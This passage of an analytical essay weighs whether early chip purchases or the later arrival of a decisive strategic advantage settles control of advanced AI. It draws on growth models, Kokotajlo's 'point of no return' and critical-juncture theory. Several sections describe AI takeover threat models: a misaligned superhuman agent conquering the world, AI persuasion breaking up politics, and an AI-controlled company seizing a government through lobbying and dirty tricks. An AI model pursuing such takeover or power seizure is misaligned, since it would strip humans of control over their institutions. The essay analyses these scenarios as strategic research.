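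The larger economy would become infinite in year ten, which can't happen, so the equation is useful only for showing the direction of change. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. But if growth worked this way for a while, the share of the country that started with 40 percent would fall to almost nothing, even though it had followed the same strategy as its rival and made no mistakes.

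This contradicts the allocation argument, which would have left it with about 40 percent. That argument depends on resources being worth no more together than apart. Christiano's 99 groups can split up without losing anything, since each does as well with its hundredth as the AI systems do with theirs. Under accelerating growth, a large economy that split into small ones would lose the advantage of its size. This is compatible with Taylor's theorem, which only guarantees the majority a minimum, but not with the idea that everyone keeps their original share.

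Anyone who thinks that compute settles the future therefore has to decide whether influence stays in proportion to resources or leads compound. Suppose a government is considering whether to block a shipment of chips that would raise a rival's share of the world's compute from 40 to 41 percent. If influence stays proportional, the shipment is worth about one percent of the future, and the rival can tolerate losing it. If leads compound, the shipment may make almost no difference, because the rival will lose anyway, but one that takes the rival from 49 to 51 percent could be worth nearly everything. A weaker country that expects to keep its 40 percent can also be patient, while one that expects to end up with nothing may want to sabotage the leader while it still can.

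Compounding growth is a more natural basis for the claim that early decisions determine who gains the advantage, but it doesn't make the holder easy to predict. Forethought points out that countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it tried to grow on its own, the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing everyone else. The United States and its allies together already have that much.

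If no single country has more than half of the world economy, the winner depends on which countries ally. Forethought gives the example of a hundred people with equal shares of an economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Like Bostrom's conspirators, people who foresee this may refuse to form the first bloc, although a shared ideology or a strong government could hold a bloc together. Alliances can also change late in the process, so someone looking at the figures years earlier might correctly predict that some bloc would dominate without knowing which one.

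The size of the initial gap also matters. With a split of 51 to 49, a bad harvest could reverse the order before the growth took off, and the argument from abruptness would apply. The compounding argument works best for the buyers when one side starts with a clear majority, stays united and can stop others from copying its technology. Forethought is unsure about the last condition, and thinks a leading country would need a concerted effort to prevent copying.

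Allocation and compounding could both be right if they applied at different times. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took control of the rest would have far more resources than any economy today. Forethought considers a country whose faster growth has given it 90 percent of the world's output. Once its technology reaches physical limits, other countries will eventually match it. But if it has claimed 90 percent of the solar system by then, its share becomes permanent. Forethought leaves open whether a country with only 60 percent of output could claim more than 90 percent of the solar system or only 60 percent.

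In that story, shares change while growth keeps speeding up, and they stop changing when somebody claims the resources that growth needs. Chip purchases in the 2020s would matter because of what grew from them, but the decisive time might come decades later, when countries agreed or failed to agree on who could own what in space. That would be too late to fit the view of those who side with the buyers, and those who side with the officials might have no disarming strike or other sudden arrival to point to.

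### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team that wrote *AI 2027*, argued that the important date is the point of no return, when people who want to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it much. This argument doesn't depend on any claim about shares. His practical concern was career planning, since someone who spends six years on a doctorate to work on AI safety may finish before AI systems control anything and still be too late to help.

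He gave three examples of how this could happen:

- A laboratory has built a superhuman AI agent and keeps it isolated from the outside world. Nobody knows how to give such a system the right goals, other groups are about to build their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. They will release theirs, and the only thing that could oppose it is another system with the wrong goals. The conquest of the world might take years, but nobody can stop it.
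- Many weak, specialised AI systems have spread through the economy. Their abilities improve much faster than the methods for keeping them safe, and they make so much money that slowing down has become politically impossible. People wish that they had built a political movement earlier, when there was less opposition.
- AI is still not very capable except at persuasion. It has made politics so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risks seriously, or it has broken up the community of people who were worried about them.

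Nobody has a decisive strategic advantage in any of these stories when the point of no return comes. The third doesn't even require generally capable AI. Kokotajlo compared his idea to a remark by the philosopher Toby Ord about climate change, where the effects come so long after their causes that the time to act is well before the disaster.

The examples show that the outcome can be settled before the advantage arrives, but they give little idea of how long the gap is likely to be. Each also depends on a pessimistic assumption. The story of the isolated agent would end differently if someone discovered how to give it good goals, or if rival laboratories saw enough to frighten them into stopping. The story of the economy assumes that political opposition to a slowdown would last, but a serious accident might change many people's minds in a week. A sceptic can accept that points of no return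 exist and still think they usually come late.

A commenter on the post made a deeper objection, using the example of a dropped one-kilogram ball. When it becomes impossible to stop the ball from hitting the ground depends on what we can use to stop it. The ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second, so a net that can hold at most 19.6 units must catch it within two seconds, while one that can hold 49 units gives us five. It would be odd to work out the ball's point of no return first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

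The reader concluded that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions. An AI takeover would happen on a definite date, but the date it became unavoidable depends on which ways of avoiding it we count as possible. For a pessimist about AI, much of the chance to prevent disaster may already be gone. The reader suggested that some of it was lost when OpenAI was founded, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on the problem in 1960, and some even when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

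Kokotajlo agreed that the point of no return isn't an objective fact about the world. He replied that his post had already defined it relative to a "we", meaning a group or even one person with some influence over the future, and that this influence could shrink drastically. He also measured the loss against the influence the group has now, so the Greeks' missed chances don't count. The point of no return comes when most of the remaining influence is gone.

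This reply is good enough for planning a career. Someone choosing between a doctorate and a job needs to know how long their own efforts can make a difference, and Wiener's choices in 1960 don't affect that. The reply is much less useful to the buyers' supporters, who want to say when the outcome was settled for everyone. Kokotajlo's date depends on which group asks and when. A group that loses half its influence by 2030 and then asks again will measure from a lower starting point. By this definition, a group that still has some influence can't have passed its own point of no return, however much it has already lost.

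Influence can also grow. People know more about AI each year, and a group that understands a danger better may be able to do more about it, even with less time left. Kokotajlo allowed that the loss of control could be gradual, and could even have begun years before he wrote. But a gradual loss that sometimes reverses has no obvious date. Kokotajlo was not acting as if the date had passed when he discussed on a podcast in July 2026 how the United States and China could agree to slow down AI development. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise the proposal, which his team calls "Plan A".

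Compounding is one reason to expect lost influence to stay lost. In RAND's simulations of competition between a leader and a follower, weak measures that the follower took early worked better than strong ones it took late, so the longer a follower waits, the stronger the measures it needs.

### Decisive for whom

If the point of no return depends on who is trying to change course, it may come at different times for the public, a government and the head of a laboratory, partly because they act at different speeds. A group's deadline for preventing an event is the date of the event minus the time its fastest effective measure would take.

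Suppose that a laboratory will finish a dangerous system in eighteen months unless someone stops it. Voters whose next election is twenty months away are already too late to stop it by voting. A legislature that needs a year to pass a law has six months left to begin. A president who could halt the work by emergency order in a month has seventeen months. The head of the laboratory, who could cancel the project in an afternoon, has almost all eighteen. The public's decisive time might therefore come years before anyone has the advantage, while the laboratory head's might come only days before.

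On this view, fewer people can affect the outcome as the arrival gets closer. The buyers' supporters and the officials' supporters could then both be right, because the decisive time differs from person to person. For a voter who wants a say in who controls advanced AI, it is probably the years before the arrival, while for an official in the imaginary state with the disarming strike, it would be the week of the discovery.

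But the order isn't fixed. A frightened legislature can pass a law in days, and a government can take over a laboratory whose head had expected to make the decision. A few people also can't do everything that a larger group could have done. The head of one laboratory can cancel that laboratory's project but can't stop rivals from finishing theirs. Two governments with public support might have been able to stop all the projects by treaty. Once it is too late for a treaty, that option may be gone for everyone, even though the laboratory head still has great power over what happens next.

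This limits how far the point of no return supports the early view. The public's loss of influence settles the outcome only if the people who still have influence were going to do much the same thing anyway. That is plausible if every laboratory head believes that a rival will finish the system regardless, because they may then all press on, and it hardly matters which of them is in charge. It is less plausible for a small group that has already beaten its rivals, such as the committee in *AI 2027*, whose members could share power or keep it. The outcome would then still be undecided, even though the public might no longer be able to influence it.

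The number of people with a choice could eventually fall to zero. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AI systems, about ten minds would "get to decide almost everything". Whoever set the values of those minds would have made the most important choice. He thought nobody could make that choice at the time, because researchers hadn't worked out how to specify an AI system's values. If companies hand over most of their decisions to AI systems before anyone learns how to specify their values, the last point of no return for humans could come while engineers are training those systems, and the engineers might not notice it.

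## How to compare two moments that are each said to be decisive

Historians often disagree about which of two periods decided an outcome, and both sides can have good evidence. Capoccia and Kelemen suggested comparing the periods on two measures. They consider a period more critical if it has a large *probability jump*, meaning it greatly raised the probability of the outcome and left it close to certain. They also consider it more critical if it has high *temporal leverage*, meaning its effects lasted much longer than the period itself.

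They combine the two factors in a score:

*C* = (*P*₂ − *P*₁) / (1 − ln *P*₂) × ln(*T* / *D*)

*P*₁ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the period, and *P*₂ is its probability when the period ends. *D* is the length of the period, *T* is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the outcome is certain when the period ends, 1 − ln *P*₂ equals 1 and has no effect on the score. If its probability is 0.35, this term roughly halves the score. The formula uses the logarithm of *T* / *D* because events in the distant past would otherwise get the highest scores, even if they had barely changed the probability.

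*P*₁ is the lowest probability rather than the starting one so that the score includes near misses. If a democracy's chance of surviving falls from 90 percent to 40 percent during an attempted coup and then recovers to 90 percent, the change from start to finish is zero. The score measures the recovery from 40 percent, so the coup attempt still counts as critical.

Capoccia and Kelemen compare two decisions. One, made years before an outcome, raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.6. The other, made a few hours before, raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. The early decision could reasonably count as more critical. By their formula, its probability jump counts for about seven times as much. They call the formula a "heuristic device" that makes people notice what they already assume when they defend one story against another, and they don't want historians to use it to calculate scores.

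### A treaty article and a month in Berlin

One of their cases is how the European Union acquired something close to a constitution. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which took effect in 1958, let national courts ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official had suggested this procedure during the negotiations, and the governments that agreed to it didn't foresee its effects. National judges began sending cases to the European court because they saw it as an ally in their domestic battles. Private litigants used the procedure to fight national policies they disliked. These cases let the court build a body of law, which it then cited to justify bolder judgments.

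Two of those judgments are much more famous than Article 177. In 1963 the court ruled that people could rely on European law directly in their national courts, and in 1964 it ruled that European law overrode any national law that conflicted with it. The European legal order couldn't have developed as it did without these doctrines, but Capoccia and Kelemen consider the rulings far less critical than the treaty article. National courts and governments took until 1979 to accept the doctrines fully, so the relevant period was sixteen years long. The court also had a constant motive to expand its power and a steady supply of cases in which to do it, so it might well have made these rulings later if it hadn't made them in 1963 and 1964.

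I think this is the most useful idea in their paper for the dispute about AI, and it doesn't need any arithmetic. Suppose the officials' analysts had not found the disarming strike in the week they did. They would still have had the same AI systems and the same reasons to look, so they would probably have found it a month or two later. As an explanation of who gained the advantage, the discovery resembles the 1963 ruling.

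The same test can also weaken the case that the chip purchases were decisive. If a country's companies would have bought the chips anyway for profit, then no particular purchase mattered much, and neither did the official who approved it. A build-up can make an outcome much more likely even if no single decision in it would have changed that outcome.

Capoccia and Kelemen's other case is the weeks before Hitler became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933. They rely on *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power*, by the historian Henry Ashby Turner, who argued that Germany could no longer return to full democracy by then but could have had a military regime. The army could have kept public order, much of the army was hostile to Hitler, and the Nazi party was losing votes. Turner identified about a dozen men whose decisions mattered. He looked for evidence that powerful interests had secretly manoeuvred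 them into their choices, and concluded that the men had been free to follow their own preferences.

The month has high temporal leverage because the regime that followed lasted twelve years, or 144 times as long. The natural logarithm of 144 is about 5. For the court's doctrines, the logarithm is only about 0.6 if we measure from 1979 to 2007, when Capoccia and Kelemen published their paper.

January 1933 is encouraging for those who side with the officials, since it shows that a few people can have a momentous choice very late in a process. But earlier events had already more or less ruled out the best option, a democratic Germany, and only the kind of dictatorship was still undecided. The arrival of a decisive strategic advantage might be similar if, by then, a treaty to share control of advanced AI was no longer possible.

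Turner could also check his claim against documents. Capoccia and Kelemen recommend looking for options that decision-makers had, considered and narrowly rejected, and for evidence of what would have followed from choosing them. Nobody can do this for a meeting that hasn't happened, so claims about what future officials will be free to do are much more speculative than Turner's claims about 1933, even when they take the same form.

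### An invented example

Suppose that a group of countries, bloc A, spends three years building up its compute and then gains the advantage over three months. Fifty years later, historians ask what made two outcomes likely. One is that bloc A's order prevailed, meaning that the world runs on institutions bloc A designed. The other is that power is shared, meaning that countries outside the bloc have a real say in those institutions. Both can be true at once. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity we treat both periods as fifty years before the outcome.

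| Outcome | Period | Probability before | Probability after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A's order prevails | Build-up | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| Bloc A's order prevails | Arrival | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| Power is shared | Build-up | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Power is shared | Arrival | 0.35 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

Dividing the rise of 0.5 by 1 − ln 0.8, which is 1.223, gives 0.409. The first score is 0.409 × 2.81, where 2.81 is the natural logarithm of 50/3.

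The build-up is more than twice as critical as the arrival in explaining whose order prevailed, but the arrival is nearly forty times as critical as the build-up in explaining why power is shared. A buyer and an official could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which period was decisive if they were explaining different outcomes without saying so.

They might also disagree about the numbers, but the table at least shows where. Someone who thinks bloc A's laws and alliances would almost force it to share power would say the build-up had raised the probability of sharing to about 0.8. The disagreement would then be about how much laws and alliances can restrain the holder of a decisive advantage, which is easier to argue about than which moment was the turning point.

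### Where the score misleads

The score is defined in a way that favours short periods. If the build-up had raised the probability of sharing power from 0.3 to 0.7, and the arrival had then raised it to 0.9, the build-up would have accounted for two-thirds of the total increase. But the build-up would score 0.83 and the arrival would score 0.96.

The result also depends on where we draw the boundaries of a period. If one three-month chip deal was responsible for the whole rise from 0.3 to 0.8 in the chance that bloc A's order prevails, the deal alone would score about 2.2, almost twice as much as the three-year build-up that contained it. Capoccia and Kelemen prefer short periods because they want scholars to study specific decisions by powerful people, and because the usual constraints are more likely to return the longer a juncture lasts. This makes sense for their purposes, but in the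 dispute about AI it favors the officials from the outset.

Outcomes that follow quickly cause a different problem. Suppose the holder launches a disarming strike six months after the build-up ends. The time to the outcome is then shorter than the three-year build-up, so the logarithm is negative, and so is the build-up's score. The build-up was therefore not a critical juncture for the strike under Capoccia and Kelemen's rule, even if it raised the strike's probability from almost nothing to 0.9. Their score suits long-lasting results such as a regime or a legal order, but it can't sensibly compare explanations of whether a holder strikes in its first few months.

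Some scholars reject putting a probability on a single past event. Dunning (2017), in *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures*, quotes the political scientist James Mahoney's argument that the real probability of such an event is either 1 or 0, because it either happened or it didn't. Dunning replies that people talk about the likelihood of past events all the time, and for good reasons. For example, a commander whose mission succeeded will still want to know whether it had been likely to fail. I think Dunning is right, and in any case the objection has little force against probabilities of future events.

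Dunning also discusses the sociologist Stanley Lieberson's warning that probabilities shrink quickly over several steps. If a process has three independent steps, and each has a 0.8 chance of staying on the expected path, the chance of reaching the expected end is only about 0.5. Anyone who gives bloc A a 0.8 chance of prevailing after the build-up, with three independent steps still to come, must think each step has about a 0.93 chance of staying on path, which is a lot of confidence to have in a fifty-year process. Supporters of compounding would answer that the steps aren't independent, because each success makes the next one easier.

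### A choice and the resolution of uncertainty

A deeper problem with the score is that a probability can jump without anyone making a choice. Suppose a woman signs a will leaving her house to her nephew and dies five years later. The nephew thinks he has an even chance of inheriting until a lawyer reads the will aloud, which takes a minute. If he then keeps the house for fifty years, the reading scores about 8.5, more than three times as much as anything in the table. But the reading didn't affect who got the house, because the woman had decided that five years earlier. Capoccia and Kelemen would not call the reading a critical juncture, since their definition requires that people's choices affect the outcome, a requirement the formula leaves out.

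An AI system's goals could be like the will. If the system gained the advantage, observers would learn what goals its engineers had given it in training and would sharply revise their probabilities. But the engineers would have chosen those goals earlier, perhaps without understanding the choice, like the governments that agreed to Article 177.

Luck can also change the probability of an outcome. A fire at a chip factory or a failed training run might decide which of two laboratories finishes first. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, by García-Montoya and Mahoney, defines a critical event as one that is both causally important for the outcome and contingent, meaning that nobody had good reason to expect it. The fire could qualify under this definition, but the 1963 ruling probably couldn't, because anyone who understood the court's motives would have expected a similar ruling eventually.

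We could separate these cases by imagining a forecaster who knows every fact about the present, including those that nobody has discovered. This forecaster would know about the will from the day the woman signed it, so the reading wouldn't change the forecast. The fire still might, if it really was a matter of chance. To tell luck from choice, we then have to ask whether particular people could have acted differently, and whether that would have changed the outcome.

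In practice, learning a fact and making a choice can come very close together. A country's submarines may be vulnerable for years before anyone finds out. Officials who learn of the vulnerability haven't yet decided anything, but the discovery gives them a decision to make, because nobody can choose to launch a strike without knowing that it is possible.

The distinction matters even more for people looking ahead. A forecaster who was sure that the arrival would raise the chance of shared power from 0.35 to 0.9 should already put the chance at 0.9. If the forecaster's estimate today is 0.35, it has to be an average over the ways things could go. For example, there might be a 35 percent chance that the arrival will raise the estimate to 0.9, and a 65 percent chance that it will lower the estimate to about 0.05. So a forecaster who predicts that a future moment will be critical is predicting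 that the probability could move a long way in either direction, and that somebody's choice will determine the direction.

Some economists have tried to detect such moments as they happen. In *Experiments about institutions*, Callen, Weigel and Yuchtman (2024) criticize scholars for usually identifying critical junctures afterwards, which leads them to pick periods in which institutions did change. In *Detecting Critical Junctures as They Unfold*, Callen, Levy and colleagues (2026) define junctures as moments of uncertainty about institutions. They trained a classifier based on a large language model to find this uncertainty in newspapers, and applied it to the archive of *The Times* of London, which has almost 12 million articles from 1800 to 2019. They concentrated on the years from 1900. Their measure detected the First World War earlier than established indices of geopolitical and economic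 risk. It was also high in some periods when no institution formally changed. The researchers conclude that uncertainty about institutions in the United States and Britain is now as high as it was in the early 1940s.

This improves on choosing junctures with hindsight, but it measures journalists' uncertainty, and journalists can be uncertain about something that others have already decided. For example, a newspaper might have reported for weeks on who would inherit the woman's house. Newspapers could also miss the arrival of a decisive strategic advantage if the officials who discovered it kept it secret.

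### Permissive and productive conditions

Another approach is to ask what each period contributed rather than which was more critical. Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, distinguishes two kinds of cause. Permissive conditions loosen the usual constraints on what people can do or what chance can change. Productive conditions operate while those constraints are loose and send different cases in different directions. If something reinforces the difference after the constraints return, the period was a critical juncture.

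In these terms, the arrival of the advantage is mainly a permissive condition. It removes the rivals' power to stop the holder, but it doesn't determine whether the holder will conquer anyone, offer a treaty or do nothing. The productive conditions would include the holder's aims, the advice it gets and the orders its AI systems will carry out. Many of these could predate the advantage by years. A president's beliefs about other countries might date from childhood, and an earlier government might have passed a law against using AI weapons without a court's approval.

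Soifer's distinction supports part of each side's case. The officials' supporters can say that the holder's aims would have had no such effect while rivals could still check the holder, and the buyers' supporters can say that removing the check would have had a quite different effect if the holder had wanted something else. But neither side can use the distinction to show that its period mattered more, because the outcome needed both kinds of condition.

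The distinction between permissive and productive conditions helps explain how an actor could gain overwhelming superiority without much happening as a result. If the United States had a decisive strategic advantage in the late 1940s, which is doubtful, then the permissive condition was present but the productive conditions were too weak. Advocates of preventive war never persuaded enough decision-makers.

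Whether those years were a critical juncture depends partly on the definition. Capoccia and Kelemen say a period can be a critical juncture even if leaders seriously consider a great change and narrowly reject it. Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, require a major change in institutions that leaves a lasting legacy. By their standard, a holder that gained the advantage and let it lapse would not have gone through a critical juncture. That seems a mistake in this case, since a decision not to conquer the world could be among the most important anyone ever made.

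Collier and Munck usefully distinguish a shock from the critical juncture that may follow it. In their example, the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 were a shock, and the critical juncture was the period afterwards in which the United States made major changes to its legal system. Some shocks lead to no juncture. The depression of the 1930s was enormous, but it didn't directly contribute to the changes in Latin American labour politics that Collier studied in earlier work. We could treat the arrival of a decisive strategic advantage as a shock, and the months or years in which the holder builds new institutions as the juncture. This would fit a holder that disarms its rivals quickly and does everything else slowly.

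### Critical antecedents

The political scientists Dan Slater and Erica Simmons put more weight on what comes before. They use the term "critical antecedents" for differences that exist before a shared juncture and combine with people's choices during it to produce different outcomes. Collier and Munck explain that these antecedents affect both the options people have during the juncture and what follows in the long run. The term is therefore narrower than "background". Electricity is part of the background to every possible AI transition, but it wouldn't explain why one holder of a decisive strategic advantage shared power and another didn't.

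The European colonisation of the Americas illustrates the idea. *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research* (Collier and Munck, 2022) summarises the economist James Robinson's account, in which colonisation was a shock that opened new opportunities for power and wealth on both continents. North America and Spanish America then developed very differently. Robinson attributes much of this to differences that predated colonisation. Britain had a constitutional monarchy while Spain and Portugal had absolute ones, and indigenous societies varied in population density and organisation.

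States that have just won a major war are a closer parallel to the holder. The same introduction describes John Ikenberry's study of the international orders that leading states tried to build after 1815, 1919, 1945 and 1989, when war had destroyed the old order. Ikenberry argues that the result depended on how unequal the powers were afterwards and on whether they were democracies. After 1945 the inequality was great and more of the leading states were democracies, and they built an order with something like a constitution. So a large gap in power doesn't have to lead to domination, and the type of government the victors had before the war ended helps to explain why. But none of these victors could dominate the whole world, and four cases are too few to say what would happen if one could.

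A critical antecedent of the advantage would be something that makes two holders with equal power behave differently. Courts that control the use of AI weapons could qualify, and so could the way engineers trained the AI systems. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes early technical and governance choices as "foundational imprints" that leave lasting traces in later models. Its examples include developers' alignment procedures and the rules about whose instructions a system should put first. If later systems inherit these rules, a decision a few engineers made in an early model could still limit what a holder can order its AI to do when the advantage arrives. But the holder might be able to retrain the systems, and then the imprint would matter much less.

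Compute could easily be a critical antecedent for who gains the advantage, but it is less likely to be one for what the holder does afterwards.

Capoccia objects that explanations of this kind tend to overlook politics. He discusses Thomas Ertman's work on Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which changed how the country elected its parliament. Ordinary people and members of the elite had wanted reform since the middle of the eighteenth century, more so in hard times than in good ones, so the conditions for it were in place for decades before it happened. Ertman explains the change by a series of decisions between 1827 and 1835, especially those of the politicians Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington. Capoccia adds that a change may narrowly fail even when conditions favour it, and that bargaining can produce a result that none of the participants wanted. Someone who knew everything about two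 rival countries' laws, chips and AI systems might still be unable to predict what their leaders would agree to in a crisis.

Almost any cause has an earlier cause behind it. Robinson traces the differences between Britain, Spain and Portugal to the collapse of the western Roman Empire, more than a thousand years before Columbus. The point of no return is hard to locate for the same reason. One sensible place to stop tracing causes back is the last period in which people could have made a different choice that would have lasted. The buyers' supporters therefore have to show both that a government could have bought more chips or fewer, and that the resulting lead would have survived until the arrival because rivals couldn't have caught up in the meantime.

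## Whether an early lead grows into dominance or fades

A country's early chip purchases can decide who gains a decisive advantage only if the lead they bring lasts until that advantage arrives. Most technological leads haven't lasted. As RAND points out, Britain lost its monopoly on industrial machinery and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors, because other countries copied the leader while the leader's improvements became harder to find. People who expect an AI lead to last have to explain why rivals wouldn't catch up in the same way.

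### A lead of 0.3 to 3 years

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a short lead could be enough for such an advantage even without a sudden jump in AI progress. He started from Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. People who accepted this forecast usually concluded that nobody could get far enough ahead to take over the world, because many projects would share the progress.

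Kokotajlo thought that several times in the last 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He gave the Germany of 1939 about a 90 percent chance of beating the entire world of 1910. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after ironclad steamships arrived. If progress ran ten times faster, a three-year lead would contain as much progress as a 30-year lead once did, and if it ran a hundred times faster, a lead of 0.3 years would.

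A project could get that far ahead without discovering more than everyone else combined. In Kokotajlo's simple model, each project can use all the public ideas plus its own private ones, so the project with the most private ideas has the most ideas in total. He expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying, since the spies would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI system could gain the advantage this way.

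The historical evidence is weaker than it looks. One reader objected that a German army sent back to 1910 would soon run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied it. Another pointed out that the 30-year figure comes from large countries, which already make up a sizeable part of the world. An AI project's spending of a billion dollars a year is only about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so the project would presumably need a much longer lead.

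Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument because of a mistake that none of these readers had noticed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. Suppose the leader has 300 private ideas that the follower lacks. If the follower gains 100 ideas a year, it needs three years to reach the leader's current position. If progress speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas are a lead of only 0.3 years. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 private ideas.

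This matters because his argument needed a three-year lead to stay three years long after the speed-up. At the old speed, the 30-year lead that was enough to conquer the world meant 3,000 ideas. At ten times that speed, the three-year lead that is supposed to be enough also means 3,000. A project with 300 private ideas has a tenth of what it needs both before and after the speed-up, so faster progress does not by itself turn an ordinary lead into a decisive one.

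Whether the leader ever gets from 300 ideas to 3,000 depends on where its ideas come from. If equally capable projects all keep their discoveries private, the leader stays the same amount of time ahead, but the gap in ideas grows as progress accelerates, like the distance between Bostrom's cyclists. But Kokotajlo thought that even the leading project would get most of its ideas, perhaps 90 percent, from public sources. Those ideas would help every project equally, so the leader's own discoveries would hardly matter.

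With 1,000 new ideas a year, such a leader would find 100 of them itself and take 900 from the public supply. If the follower took the same 900 and found 90 of its own, the gap would grow from 300 ideas to 310 in a year. The follower, which had been three years behind at the old speed, would now be less than four months behind.

Kokotajlo kept part of his conclusion. He guessed, without giving a calculation, that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. His correction makes secrecy much more important than speed. The more the leading laboratories keep their research to themselves, the less their rivals can learn from it, and the more an early lead is worth.

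### The cost of keeping ideas private

A company that keeps its best ideas private gives up the money it could make from them, as Christiano pointed out in reply to the original post. Companies let others use their technology because they get paid, and they spend the money on developing more. They also need chips, power and other firms' inventions. If AI research is producing very valuable technology, a project that sells its technology will soon be able to buy far more compute than one that doesn't.

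Suppose two laboratories each have $10 billion a year to spend. One sells its technology and doubles its budget every year, while the other keeps its ideas secret and receives the same $10 billion each year from patient investors. After three years the first laboratory is spending $80 billion a year, and the second would need ideas good enough to offset an eightfold difference in spending.

Kokotajlo had expected investors to fund the hoarding project. DeepMind, now part of Google, was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept funding it. But he later accepted that this might not work in a fast-growing economy, because investors who could afford to fund the leading project one year could be unable to three years later unless they had a share in somebody's sales.

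A laboratory might avoid the choice by selling the use of its technology without revealing how it works. Wei Dai gave the example of Google's search engine, and AI companies do something similar when they sell access to a model that stays on their own computers. This is a good reply to Christiano about money, but it doesn't keep everything secret, because customers in other countries can use the model's answers to train their own models, as Forethought notes.

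A government can fund a secret project by taxing companies that sell AI. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead of others and "eventually be able to win a war handily", so his objection applies mainly to companies. Kokotajlo found this only partly reassuring, because he had never imagined a company fighting the American government. He worried that a company, probably one already controlled by its own AI systems, would take over the government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks.

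### Growing past the rest of the world

A country might also gain the advantage by outgrowing the rest. In a study for Forethought, Tom Davidson points out that this wouldn't require attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He argues that accelerating growth would multiply an early lead, and that claiming the resources of space could then make the lead permanent.

The argument from accelerating growth resembles the example of the two cars on a still day, but it concerns output instead of ideas. Suppose one economy is 50 percent larger than another and both grow by 3 percent a year. The larger one is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years ahead, but the ratio between their outputs rises as growth speeds up. When output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

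Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States from a quarter of world output to the more than half it would need to dominate. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 percent to 8 percent. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would be about 72 percent of the total. The comparison is weak because Britain's rise took four centuries and still left plenty of other countries able to resist.

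No country can produce everything it needs. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, has learned over decades. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. He doesn't think this would stop a determined leader, which would still have more than half of the world's remaining output. The leader could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten a break to get better terms.

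Davidson worries much more about copying. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technologies that others had already developed. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time. He thinks that even this graph made similar systems much easier to build. Robots and chips would be even harder to protect, because anyone who got hold of one could take it apart.

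He also expects the leader's own companies to spread the technology. In his example, American AI systems tell German workers how to use existing German factories to build advanced robots, which could then build more robots in Germany. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American companies could earn a great deal from such deals and would compete to make them. Washington could forbid the sales, but it would give up a lot of money and might lose the customers to Chinese companies.

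Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also outgrow the world, since it could overrule companies that wanted to sell abroad.

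Early chip purchases are less likely to decide the winner because a government would have to keep turning down profitable sales for years to preserve the lead, and its successor could allow them again. Companies and voters who wanted the money would have many chances to change the policy.

A single company would find it harder to outgrow the world, though easier to keep its own secrets. Davidson imagines a company that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and must end up with more factories and machines than everyone else owns. He values everyone else's at about $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion worth and had nine months, that amount would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. He had estimated that doubling would take about a year soon after human-level AI, which would leave the company with about $1.7 trillion. He later thought the company's chances were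 better than this, because its AI might improve a great deal before the race to build machines began.

Even a country that outgrew everyone else might not dominate them. Sam Winter-Levy told Davidson that the American economy is already 15 times as large as Russia's and about 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that growth on such a scale would also bring the technology to disarm them. He may be right, but outgrowing the world would then be a means to a disarming strike, and it would lose much of its appeal as a peaceful route to dominance.

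### How fast followers copy

Followers can use the leader's work to catch up. *Against racing to AGI* argues that reaching the frontier is easier than pushing it forward, partly because followers can learn from the leader's models. Followers can also steal those models. According to the paper, no laboratory can currently stop a well-resourced state from doing this, although the thief still needs enough chips to run the model and enough skill to improve it.

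*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) goes further and disputes that leads in AI last at all. The paper notes that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China but hasn't gained a durable lead in capability from it. It also notes that the cost of running AI models fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Cheaper models put older abilities within reach of more countries, but they also help the leader, which can run more copies of its best model.

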